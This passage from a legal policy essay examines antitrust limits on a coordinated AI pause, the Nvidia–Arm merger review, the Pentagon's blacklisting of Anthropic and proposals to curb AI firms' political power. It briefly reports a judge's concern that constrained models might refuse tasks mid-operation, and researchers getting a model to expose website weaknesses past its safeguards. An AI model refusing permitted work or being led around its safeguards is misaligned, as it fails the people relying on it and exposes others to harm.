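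Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would be much broader than the waiver Amodei described in September, which was for conversations. The "moat" in the title is business jargon for anything that keeps competitors out.

The accusation fits some kinds of slowdown better than others. If only the leading companies paused, they could lose their lead, because a competitor three months behind could catch up in three months. But if every developer had to satisfy expensive safety rules, the leaders could afford them more easily than a newcomer. If all the leaders slowed equally, the company in front would stay there while spending less. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*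 (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The administration preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms in three parts: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

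By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay required no antitrust exemption, because a company acting alone may slow its own research.

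### When public statements become an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", so the subscribers must first prove an agreement, which need not be written or secret. The Supreme Court said in 1984 that a plaintiff must show a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar behaviour by competitors does not prove that commitment by itself.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the large regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had reportedly said that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw out the complaint, noting that the executive had also called such competition a poor business model, so his company had reason to stay out whatever the others did.

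As evidence, the statements of 12 September have a similar weakness. Four executives supported a policy but did not publicly settle how much each company would slow down, when it would start or who would check compliance. Altman's reply was mostly about federal rules. Each executive could also have had his own reasons for sounding cautious, such as public opinion or the prospect of regulation.

But each telephone company could profit from staying in its own territory even if the others did not, whereas Anthropic had said that pausing alone would achieve little. Courts see a sign of agreement when a company does something that makes sense only if its competitors do it too. The federal appeals court for the region where the subscribers sued also held in 1990, in a case about petrol prices, that competitors can reach an agreement through public announcements. The subscribers' case would be much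 stronger if OpenAI and Google delayed their next models soon after Anthropic did and could not explain why.

The FTC can also use section 5 of the FTC Act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepted. In 2006 it obtained a consent order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had described, on a call with investors, the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. Anthropic's conditional promise in June had a similar form but was far less specific, and Amodei's later request for the government's help is hard to describe as an invitation to a secret cartel.

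The subscribers also have to show harm. To get damages, they must show that they have already lost something, but by METR's estimate Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. To get an injunction, they need only show a threatened loss, but a judge would want more evidence than an essay and three replies.

### A pause as a limit on output

If the companies did sign an agreement to pause, the subscribers could easily prove this first element. The court would then decide whether to examine the agreement's effects. Courts usually condemn agreements to produce less without examining their effects, as they do with price-fixing. Felstead thinks a court could well treat a pause the same way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

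The Justice Department has treated slower innovation as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they accepted a consent decree. The alleged conspiracy delayed a technology that protected the public, so nobody could defend it as a safety measure, but the legal theory did not depend on which technology the carmakers delayed.

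The details of a pause affect the risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme, and a law requiring a pause would be a further possibility:

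| Arrangement | What each company promises the others | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Nothing | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Nothing directly, but one company's failed test can stop the others' work | Moderate |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | To pause when another company's model fails | High |
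| A statute requires them all to pause | Nothing | Very low |

The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding would be safer in court, but each company would suspect the others of secretly continuing development. Anthropic wants verification for this reason, so the kind of pause it considers worthwhile would also carry the most antitrust risk.

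### The engineers' safety defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the kind of defense a company would naturally give for the pause, which is that it protects people. The society's code of ethics prohibited members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, which might make buildings and bridges dangerous.

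Justice John Paul Stevens called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so a court could not consider whether it was bad for a particular trade. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also kill people. If danger were a defence, the makers of all these products could form cartels, and little would be left of the statute.

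The Court has kept to this position. In 1986 it rejected a similar argument from dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients. In 2021 it unanimously told the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) that anyone seeking special treatment for a restraint that serves social objectives should ask Congress.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had bought nothing. The scale of the harm is a real difference from engineering, but the harm to non-buyers is a weaker one, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Stevens knew of such harm and still refused to consider it.

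The engineers' ban covered simple and difficult projects alike, for experienced and inexperienced clients, which made safety look like a pretext. A narrow pause would have a clear advantage over it, because AI companies that stopped work only after a failed test, and only on similar models, could show that they had restrained competition no more than they needed to. That would help if the court considered the agreement's justifications at all.

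Lower courts have occasionally been more receptive. In 1993 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reviewed an agreement among MIT and the Ivy League universities to match the financial aid they offered each student. The court told the trial judge to take seriously the claim that the agreement let more poor students attend. But it partly treated wider access as a gain for competition, because more students could choose among the universities. AI companies would find it hard to argue that a pause gives anyone more choice.

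Stevens left professions some room to make joint rules that improve competition, and AI companies could use that room. If they all agreed to publish the results of the same safety tests, for example, buyers could compare models more easily and the companies would compete harder on safety. But an agreement not to release better models until spring would reduce competition.

### What AI companies can do without an exemption

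Much of the cooperation that safety researchers want does not limit what anyone sells. Felstead (2025) lists three examples in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*: testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and sharing computers for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they can share some safety information. The companies can reduce their legal risk further by keeping prices, customers and release dates out of these exchanges.

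They can also develop common standards, but this also has risks. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic ones. They recruited about 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving the plastic pipes, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. They said they were worried about toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court refused to shield their conduct from antitrust liability. It accepted that safety standards can benefit buyers if the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result. A body in which the four leading AI companies wrote the tests that newcomers had to pass would struggle to meet that condition.

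A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. These procedures can be slow, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic both agencies promised to answer urgent requests within a week of receiving the necessary information.

Anthropic asked in 2024 for general guidance on safety cooperation. That December the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. In new guidelines, the agencies could specify which kinds of safety agreement they would judge by their effects and which they would treat as cartels.

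If Amodei was requesting a waiver that would stop other people from suing, none of this would provide it. A business review letter does not bind a state attorney general or a ChatGPT subscriber. In 1940 oil companies defended their programme to prop up petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised. For the same reason, Trump's signature on the White House accord would not protect companies that used it to justify a joint slowdown.

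Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under a law first passed in 1984, courts must judge a research venture by its effects, and members who notify the government in advance face claims only for actual losses, not three times that amount. But the law generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, as a pause would.

Companies may jointly ask Congress for stricter rules, because the law protects petitioning the government. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. If a statute ordered every developer to stop at a certain point, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers such a statute the cleanest solution, but in June he thought it was the least likely in the near term.

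### Why both schools oppose an exemption

Hardly anyone in the competition debate supports the request. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts of varied political views about it and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One wrote that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI because the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe.

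The expert whose answer was closest to the consumer welfare standard objected even to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition. This expert thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prohibited such weighing, and that officials who accepted one social benefit would soon have to consider many others. Another expert, who was willing to consider an exemption, worried about a slippery slope if the companies coordinated without one.

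Neo-Brandeisians reach the same conclusion from a different starting point. Hanley and Rao (2026), of the antimonopoly group Open Markets Institute, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They think the companies can structure their safety talks without an exemption until Washington has better leadership.

Their position fits the school's wider view. Teachout and Khan warned in 2014 about large companies that set policy as governments do. Four companies deciding together how fast a technology should reach the public would be an example. A neo-Brandeisian can agree that AI is dangerous and still want elected officials to make that decision.

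Both schools would probably deny the companies a safety defence in court. The consumer welfare school would exclude safety from the case because it is not an economic effect. Neo-Brandeisians would find the denial harder to justify, because some of them want courts to consider political danger when an enforcer raises it.

### The same rule for harm and benefit

Under current competition law, courts ignore most harm to society when an enforcer accuses a company and most benefit to society when a company defends itself. Suppose a judge hears two cases. In one, the leading company from the previous section races ahead through its own research. In the other, four companies agree to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. The judge excludes the danger of AI from both cases, so the leading company wins and the four companies probably lose.

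The rule treats both sides alike, but in both cases it favours faster development. Competition law is based on the assumption that the public gains when companies compete, and AI companies compete mainly by releasing better models sooner. In the earlier subscription example, an improved service is worth $60 a month to a customer instead of $50, so a 90-day delay costs that customer about $30. If the delay also prevents an attack on a hospital that has no subscription, that benefit counts as zero under the consumer welfare standard.

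The symmetry is imperfect because either side can argue about safety as part of a product's quality. Companies could defend a joint testing standard by showing that it improved the safeguards customers pay for. A ban on releasing new models would be harder to defend this way, since customers who think a new model is unsafe can keep using the old one.

Enforcers can also consider social effects when choosing cases, as they did when they spared oil companies and AT&T for defence reasons. That discretion is unlikely to help AI companies that want to slow down now, given what the administration has said about them.

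A legislature or an enforcement agency could allow social benefits as a defence without making social harm an offence. Britain's competition authority did something like this for climate change in 2023. Its guidance lets companies that agree to cut emissions count the benefit to all British consumers, including those who do not buy the product. A similar policy for AI safety would let companies count the benefit to the hospital. But the agency would have to judge whether the danger was real and whether a pause would reduce it, and much of the evidence would come from the companies that wanted the pause.

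Congress could also do the reverse and let enforcers allege social harm while barring companies from using social benefit as a defence. This has some justification, because an enforcer has to persuade a judge before anything happens, whereas companies that agree to slow down have already decided for everyone else. But the defence would be hard to keep out. A company accused of having too much military power would answer that its lead protected the country from China, and a judge weighing that danger could hardly ignore the answer.

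## Nvidia–Arm and Anthropic, where governments used security law

Governments have other laws for national security, which is one reason judges can leave security out of competition cases. When the American chip company Nvidia tried to buy the British chip designer Arm in 2020, Britain examined the deal under competition law and on security grounds at the same time. In 2026 the US Department of Defense used procurement law against Anthropic after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its AI model Claude.

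### Nvidia's bid for Arm

Arm designs processors but does not make them. It licenses its designs to companies that compete with one another, and nearly every smartphone contains a chip based on them. People in the industry called Arm their Switzerland because it was neutral. In September 2020 Nvidia, whose chips are used to train most advanced AI models, agreed to buy Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for about $40 billion.

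Nvidia and Arm barely competed with each other, so Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the FTC feared foreclosure rather than high market shares. Foreclosure happens when a company that controls something its rivals need withholds it or supplies a worse version. According to the OECD's 2026 report *National security considerations in competition enforcement*, the CMA thought the merged company might have both the ability and the incentive to do this.

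The incentive comes from owning both businesses. Suppose a rival chip maker pays Arm $1 for each of the million chips it sells. An independent Arm that refused to license its next design would lose $1 million and gain nothing. If Nvidia owned Arm, and one in ten of the rival's customers then switched to an Nvidia chip that earned $50 profit, refusing would pay:

(100,000 × $50) − (1,000,000 × $1) = $4 million

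Nvidia could get part of this gain without an open refusal, for example by giving rivals new designs late or with less technical support.

Lewis Silkin's *Technology mergers set to be subject to increased scrutiny*, a law firm's summary, lists data centres, gaming and self-driving cars among the markets where the CMA expected the merger to reduce innovation and make products more expensive or worse. Nvidia offered to accept limits on its future behaviour, but the CMA found this inadequate. The FTC sued to block the merger in December 2021, citing its effects on chips for driver assistance, data-centre networking and cloud computing. It also said that chip makers shared confidential plans with Arm and would be reluctant to do so if a competitor owned it.

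### A second track for security

On 19 April 2021 the British government issued a public interest intervention notice on Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, citing national security under the Enterprise Act 2002. Such a notice gives a minister the final decision on a merger that the Competition and Markets Authority would otherwise decide alone. Arm already had a foreign owner, but officials pointed out that critical infrastructure and defence equipment depend on semiconductors.

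The minister and the CMA had separate jobs. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Dowden, the Digital Secretary, said he had asked the CMA for its conclusions on competition, but only for a summary of what others told it about security. The CMA reported that summer, leaving him to choose between an in-depth investigation on both grounds and one on competition alone. In November, his successor chose an investigation on both grounds. DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of Arm Limited by NVIDIA Corporation*, a notice from the Digital Secretary's department, gave the CMA 24 weeks to report back.

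The minister had to accept the CMA's findings on competition, but could block a merger on security grounds even if it did not harm competition. Ministers can also use a public-interest test to approve a merger. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the government let Lloyds TSB buy a failing competitor, HBOS, to protect financial stability, although the competition authority expected the merger to reduce competition.

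Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges". By then they faced the FTC's lawsuit, an in-depth EU investigation, a review in China and the CMA's inquiry in Britain. The CMA had not finished, so no British minister had to decide whether the deal threatened national security. The competition objections might well have stopped it anyway.

### Measuring power over opinion

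The Enterprise Act also contains a test for a kind of political power. Since 2003 ministers have been able to intervene in media mergers to protect a "sufficient plurality of persons with control of the media enterprises" that serve each audience. They can also intervene to protect accurate news and free expression of opinion in newspapers.

Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox faced this test when it tried to buy the 61 per cent of the broadcaster Sky that it did not own. The Murdoch family already controlled the Sun and the Times through another company. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds in April 2017. A year later the CMA found that the deal would harm the public interest by giving the family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. The family's news outlets and Sky's together reached nearly a third of the population, and only the BBC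 and ITN had larger shares of news consumption. The CMA recommended making Fox sell Sky News, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky that autumn.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, measures influence partly by "share of references". It asks people which news sources they use and how often, then calculates the share of their answers that refer to each owner's outlets. If 100 people name 500 sources in total, and 100 of those have the same owner, that owner's share is 20 per cent, regardless of its revenue. Parliament set no percentage at which media plurality becomes insufficient, so the decision requires a good deal of judgement.

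Ofcom could probably measure a chatbot's influence on the news in the same way. But the statutory test applies only when media companies merge, so an AI developer would not trigger it by building a popular product that supplied a third of the country with its news. Ofcom warned in 2012 that growth could reduce plurality without any merger and recommended regular reviews, but Parliament did not adopt them.

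German broadcasting law presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion once its channels reach 30 per cent of the annual television audience, even if it grew by making popular programmes. The regulator can then require the company to give up stakes in other channels or give airtime to independent producers. A legislature can therefore make power over opinion part of a liability test without requiring a merger or misconduct, though this law applies only to television.

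### Screening buyers and investors

Britain now handles security concerns about deals mostly under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect a month before Nvidia abandoned Arm. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, computing hardware and defence. The government can also call in other deals for review, usually for up to five years afterwards. It can block deals or impose conditions without having to show any effect on competition.

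The Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, and assets as well as companies. The first deal that ministers blocked, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. But the Act applies only to acquisitions, and a laboratory that trains a dangerous model on its own computers has not acquired control of anything as the Act defines it.

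The European Commission reviews the largest mergers on competition grounds alone, but Article 21(4) of the EU merger regulation lets member states act to protect public security, media plurality and the soundness of banks and insurers. Britain, then an EU member, used this exception in the Sky case. A government needs the Commission's approval to protect any other interest. A state can use the exception to block a merger that the Commission has cleared, but not to allow one that the Commission has prohibited.

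The Commission also checks whether governments use the exception honestly. In 2022 it ruled that Hungary had broken the regulation by vetoing an Austrian insurer's purchase of Hungarian businesses without showing a genuine threat to a fundamental interest of society.

The United States screens foreign investment through an interagency committee, CFIUS, and the president can block a deal that threatens national security. In 2018 Donald Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm, after officials warned that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's research and leave Huawei to dominate 5G. The law applies only to foreign buyers and investors, so it would not have covered the same bid from an American company.

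### Which security concerns count in a competition case

The OECD concludes, much as O'Keefe did about American courts, that security concerns count in merger control only if an authority can express them as effects on competition. It gives the example of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, whose merger the European Commission prohibited in 2019. The companies argued that competition from Chinese manufacturers would constrain them. The Commission found that Chinese suppliers were unlikely to win major European signalling contracts within five years, partly because some railway operators had security worries about buying from them. Those worries reduced the competition Siemens and Alstom faced, and the Commission could consider this effect without deciding whether the worries were justified.

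The same approach applies to a dominant company acting alone. If it cuts rivals off from a critical technology, it may both harm competition and make the country more dependent on the company, and an enforcer can act on the harm to competition. The OECD assigns concerns that involve no such harm to investment screening, procurement, public-interest powers and industrial policy. This division works well for Nvidia's bid or the Siemens merger, where a government could use either competition law or these other powers. The public-interest and screening laws offer no such alternative when a company grows through its own research.

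### Two limits on the use of Claude

The US government's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would choose and kill targets on their own. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

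On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out these events, most of which neither side disputes.

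Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. If the accusation was true, Anthropic was seeking a fairly direct form of military power.

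The formal designation on 3 March relied on two procurement laws. Congress wrote both with sabotage and espionage in mind, but worded them differently and assigned legal challenges under them to different courts.

| | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions to it, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
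| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

### Two courts disagree

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation went beyond the statute. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which an official complained, among other things, that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

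The memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. Once the company has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model, change it or shut it down, and the two restrictions existed only in the contract. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but the statute did not let Hegseth ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

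The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

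The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. This reading let the majority treat the company as a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the whole definition as covering deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon thought unreasonable would count as a supply chain risk.

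The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of what it said, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Lin's finding answers the fear of remote interference but only partly answers Katsas's concern, since a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing the model before using it, as it already does.

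The Pentagon had a real interest at stake. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. That is a good reason not to buy Claude, but it does not explain why the government needed a law against sabotage. Lawfare, a website about national security law, lists ordinary alternatives, such as ending contracts early, declining to renew them, or telling a main contractor not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on a particular project.

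On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, even though Lin has set aside the designation under the other law.

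Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The designation did not reduce the company's technical lead. In April, while the designation was in force, Anthropic discussed its Mythos model with White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had started using the model.

### The power to compel supply

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which, as Lin pointed out, would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

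Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of priority orders a year without needing a declared emergency, mostly for routine supplies. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years.

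It is unclear whether such an order could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms, since every version of its Pentagon contract had contained them. It would have had more trouble arguing that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not supply, because the limits were only contractual. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth chose the designation instead of an order.

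Presidents have used other parts of the Act on companies that had not agreed to sell the government anything. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Act that required developers to report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act also lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence and gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. AI companies that wanted to slow down together might use this provision, but officials would have to approve and supervise the agreement.

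The Act does not let a president take over a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

### A domestic company that simply grew

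Without acquiring Arm, Nvidia went on selling its own chips to AI developers and in 2025 became the first company worth $5 trillion. It needed no approval for this growth, which illustrates the gap in merger and investment law. However, the United States has used export controls since 2022 to restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China.

The government has also used export controls on an AI model. In June 2026 it restricted exports of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that the government acted after Amazon researchers got the model to reveal weaknesses in websites, which was evidence of a possible way around its safeguards.

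The hypothetical AI company with an eight-month lead from its own research would face these tools:

| Tool | What it requires | What the government can do | Would it apply to the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public-interest test | A merger | Block it or set conditions | No |
| National Security and Investment Act | An acquisition of a stake or asset | Block it or set conditions | No |
| CFIUS | A foreign buyer or investor | Block or undo the deal | Only if foreigners invest |
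| Supply chain designation | A federal purchase | Exclude the company's products | Yes, as a supplier |
| Defense Production Act | An order needed for national defence | Compel supply | Probably |
| Export controls | A transfer abroad or to foreigners | Restrict or ban it | Yes, for foreign users |

An American government could therefore act against the leader without proving monopoly power, but each of the three tools it might use covers only some of the company's dealings. A designation would make the armed forces less dependent on the leader's models but leave the company free to use them. Export controls would keep the models from foreign customers but would not stop the company from using them to advise American politicians. If the leader sold nothing to the government and kept its best model inside the country for its own staff, officials would have nothing to exclude and no export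 to ban. They could still try to order access for the armed forces under the Defense Production Act, but the company would keep the model and could continue to use it.

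## Proposals to make political power a ground for action

Congress could close the gap in existing security law with a statute that let enforcers act against a company because it had too much political power. Congress would have to define "too much", find a way to measure it, and decide whether a company that had gained its power honestly should still lose it. Most neo-Brandeisians avoid these difficulties by proposing rules with simpler triggers, such as a company's size or the businesses it runs, so that enforcers don't have to prove political power even though it is the reason for the rule.

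### Rules for each layer of the AI industry

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In their example, ChatGPT was an application that used an OpenAI model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. They argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers and can use that position against anyone who builds on those layers.

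Their reasons are partly political. If most sources of information relied on the same few models, the owners of those models could influence what people talked about. They also share the worry about an army that relies on one supplier. But a regulator would not have to show that any of this had happened before applying the rules they suggest:

| Layer | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Chips | Subsidies that help new manufacturers; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
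| Cloud computing | Separate ownership from models and applications; access for everyone at published prices; easier switching; a publicly owned cloud |
| Models and data | Equal access to models and large stores of data; shared training; cooperatives that users own |
| Applications | Few direct rules, since opening the lower layers should bring in more competitors |

Many of these rules come from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so they had no reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it in a similar way. Google could then keep its cloud business or its Gemini models, but not both.

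A milder rule would let a company run both businesses if it charged outsiders the same prices as it charged itself. Suppose a cloud company can provide a chip for $2 an hour and charges every AI developer $3, including its own model division. The extra dollar its own division pays stays inside the company, but it is a real cost to a rival developer. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against AT&T, which charged other internet providers a high price for access to its lines while selling its own internet service at a low price. Separation avoids this problem and is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to check what a company owns.

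Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits, which usually come after the damage and deal with one company at a time. Victims may also be afraid to sue a company that supplies their computing power. Waiting is also risky because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to control it early, and by the time they know enough, the industry may be powerful enough to stop them.

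Their argument is stronger for chips than for models, where about a dozen providers were competing by 2026. Separation would also do little about the hypothetical company with an eight-month lead, unless it also sold cloud computing. A rule on equal access to models might affect that company more. If it used its private model to sell security testing, a regulator could make it offer the model to other testers on the same terms, but this would give more people a hacking tool. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest the government could license users, which would reduce the danger but make access much less equal.

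### Limits on company size

Hovenkamp traces Zephyr Teachout's proposal for a limit on company size to a 2014 paper in which she presented antitrust as a kind of campaign finance reform, and to her book *Break 'Em Up* (2020). A company would break such a law by exceeding the limit, even if it had plenty of competitors and treated them fairly. The law's aim would be political, but an enforcer would need little more than the company's accounts to prove a violation.

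American law already sets some limits on size. Since 1994 a bank has generally been unable to buy a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. The limit applies only to acquisitions, so a bank may still pass 10 per cent by attracting customers.

Congress went further with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. A few holding companies controlled much of the country's private electricity supply, and they fought the bill hard. A Senate investigation found that agents for one company had sent Congress telegrams in the names of people who knew nothing about the messages. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reduce most holding companies to a single connected system each, and the SEC did not have to prove that a company had excluded competitors. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1946. Congress repealed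 the Act in 2005.

The electricity companies' power came from owning utilities across many states, so a limit on what they owned addressed it fairly directly. Size is a worse guide to the power that comes from AI. A limit on sales would apply to Walmart long before it applied to a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers. A limit on computing power would be better, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, after two years a company could do with the permitted amount what had once taken eight times as much.

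### Public shares in AI companies

Another idea, which attracted new interest in 2026, is for the public to own part of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and a national fund would distribute the proceeds to adult citizens. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years.

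Altman's scheme would use a company's value as the trigger for action, whereas the US government has acquired other stakes by bargaining. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In June it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

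None of these arrangements uses political power as its test. Political power is a stronger reason for a golden share than for an ordinary one, because owning a tenth of a company without controlling any votes does little to restrain its executives. Such a stake would give the public some of the profits from a lead in AI, but the government would also lose money if it weakened the company. A golden share gives control to the president, who could use it for political ends.

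The cooperatives that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would spread control more widely. For example, users might earn a stake in a model by contributing data, and vote on how to run it. This could suit a new public research project, but the shareholders of a leading AI company seem to have little reason to agree to it. If Congress forced them to hand over their shares, it would probably have to compensate them.

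### Do mergers and concentration lead to more lobbying?

Neo-Brandeisians generally assume that concentrated markets give companies more political influence. Two studies of American lobbying have tested this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

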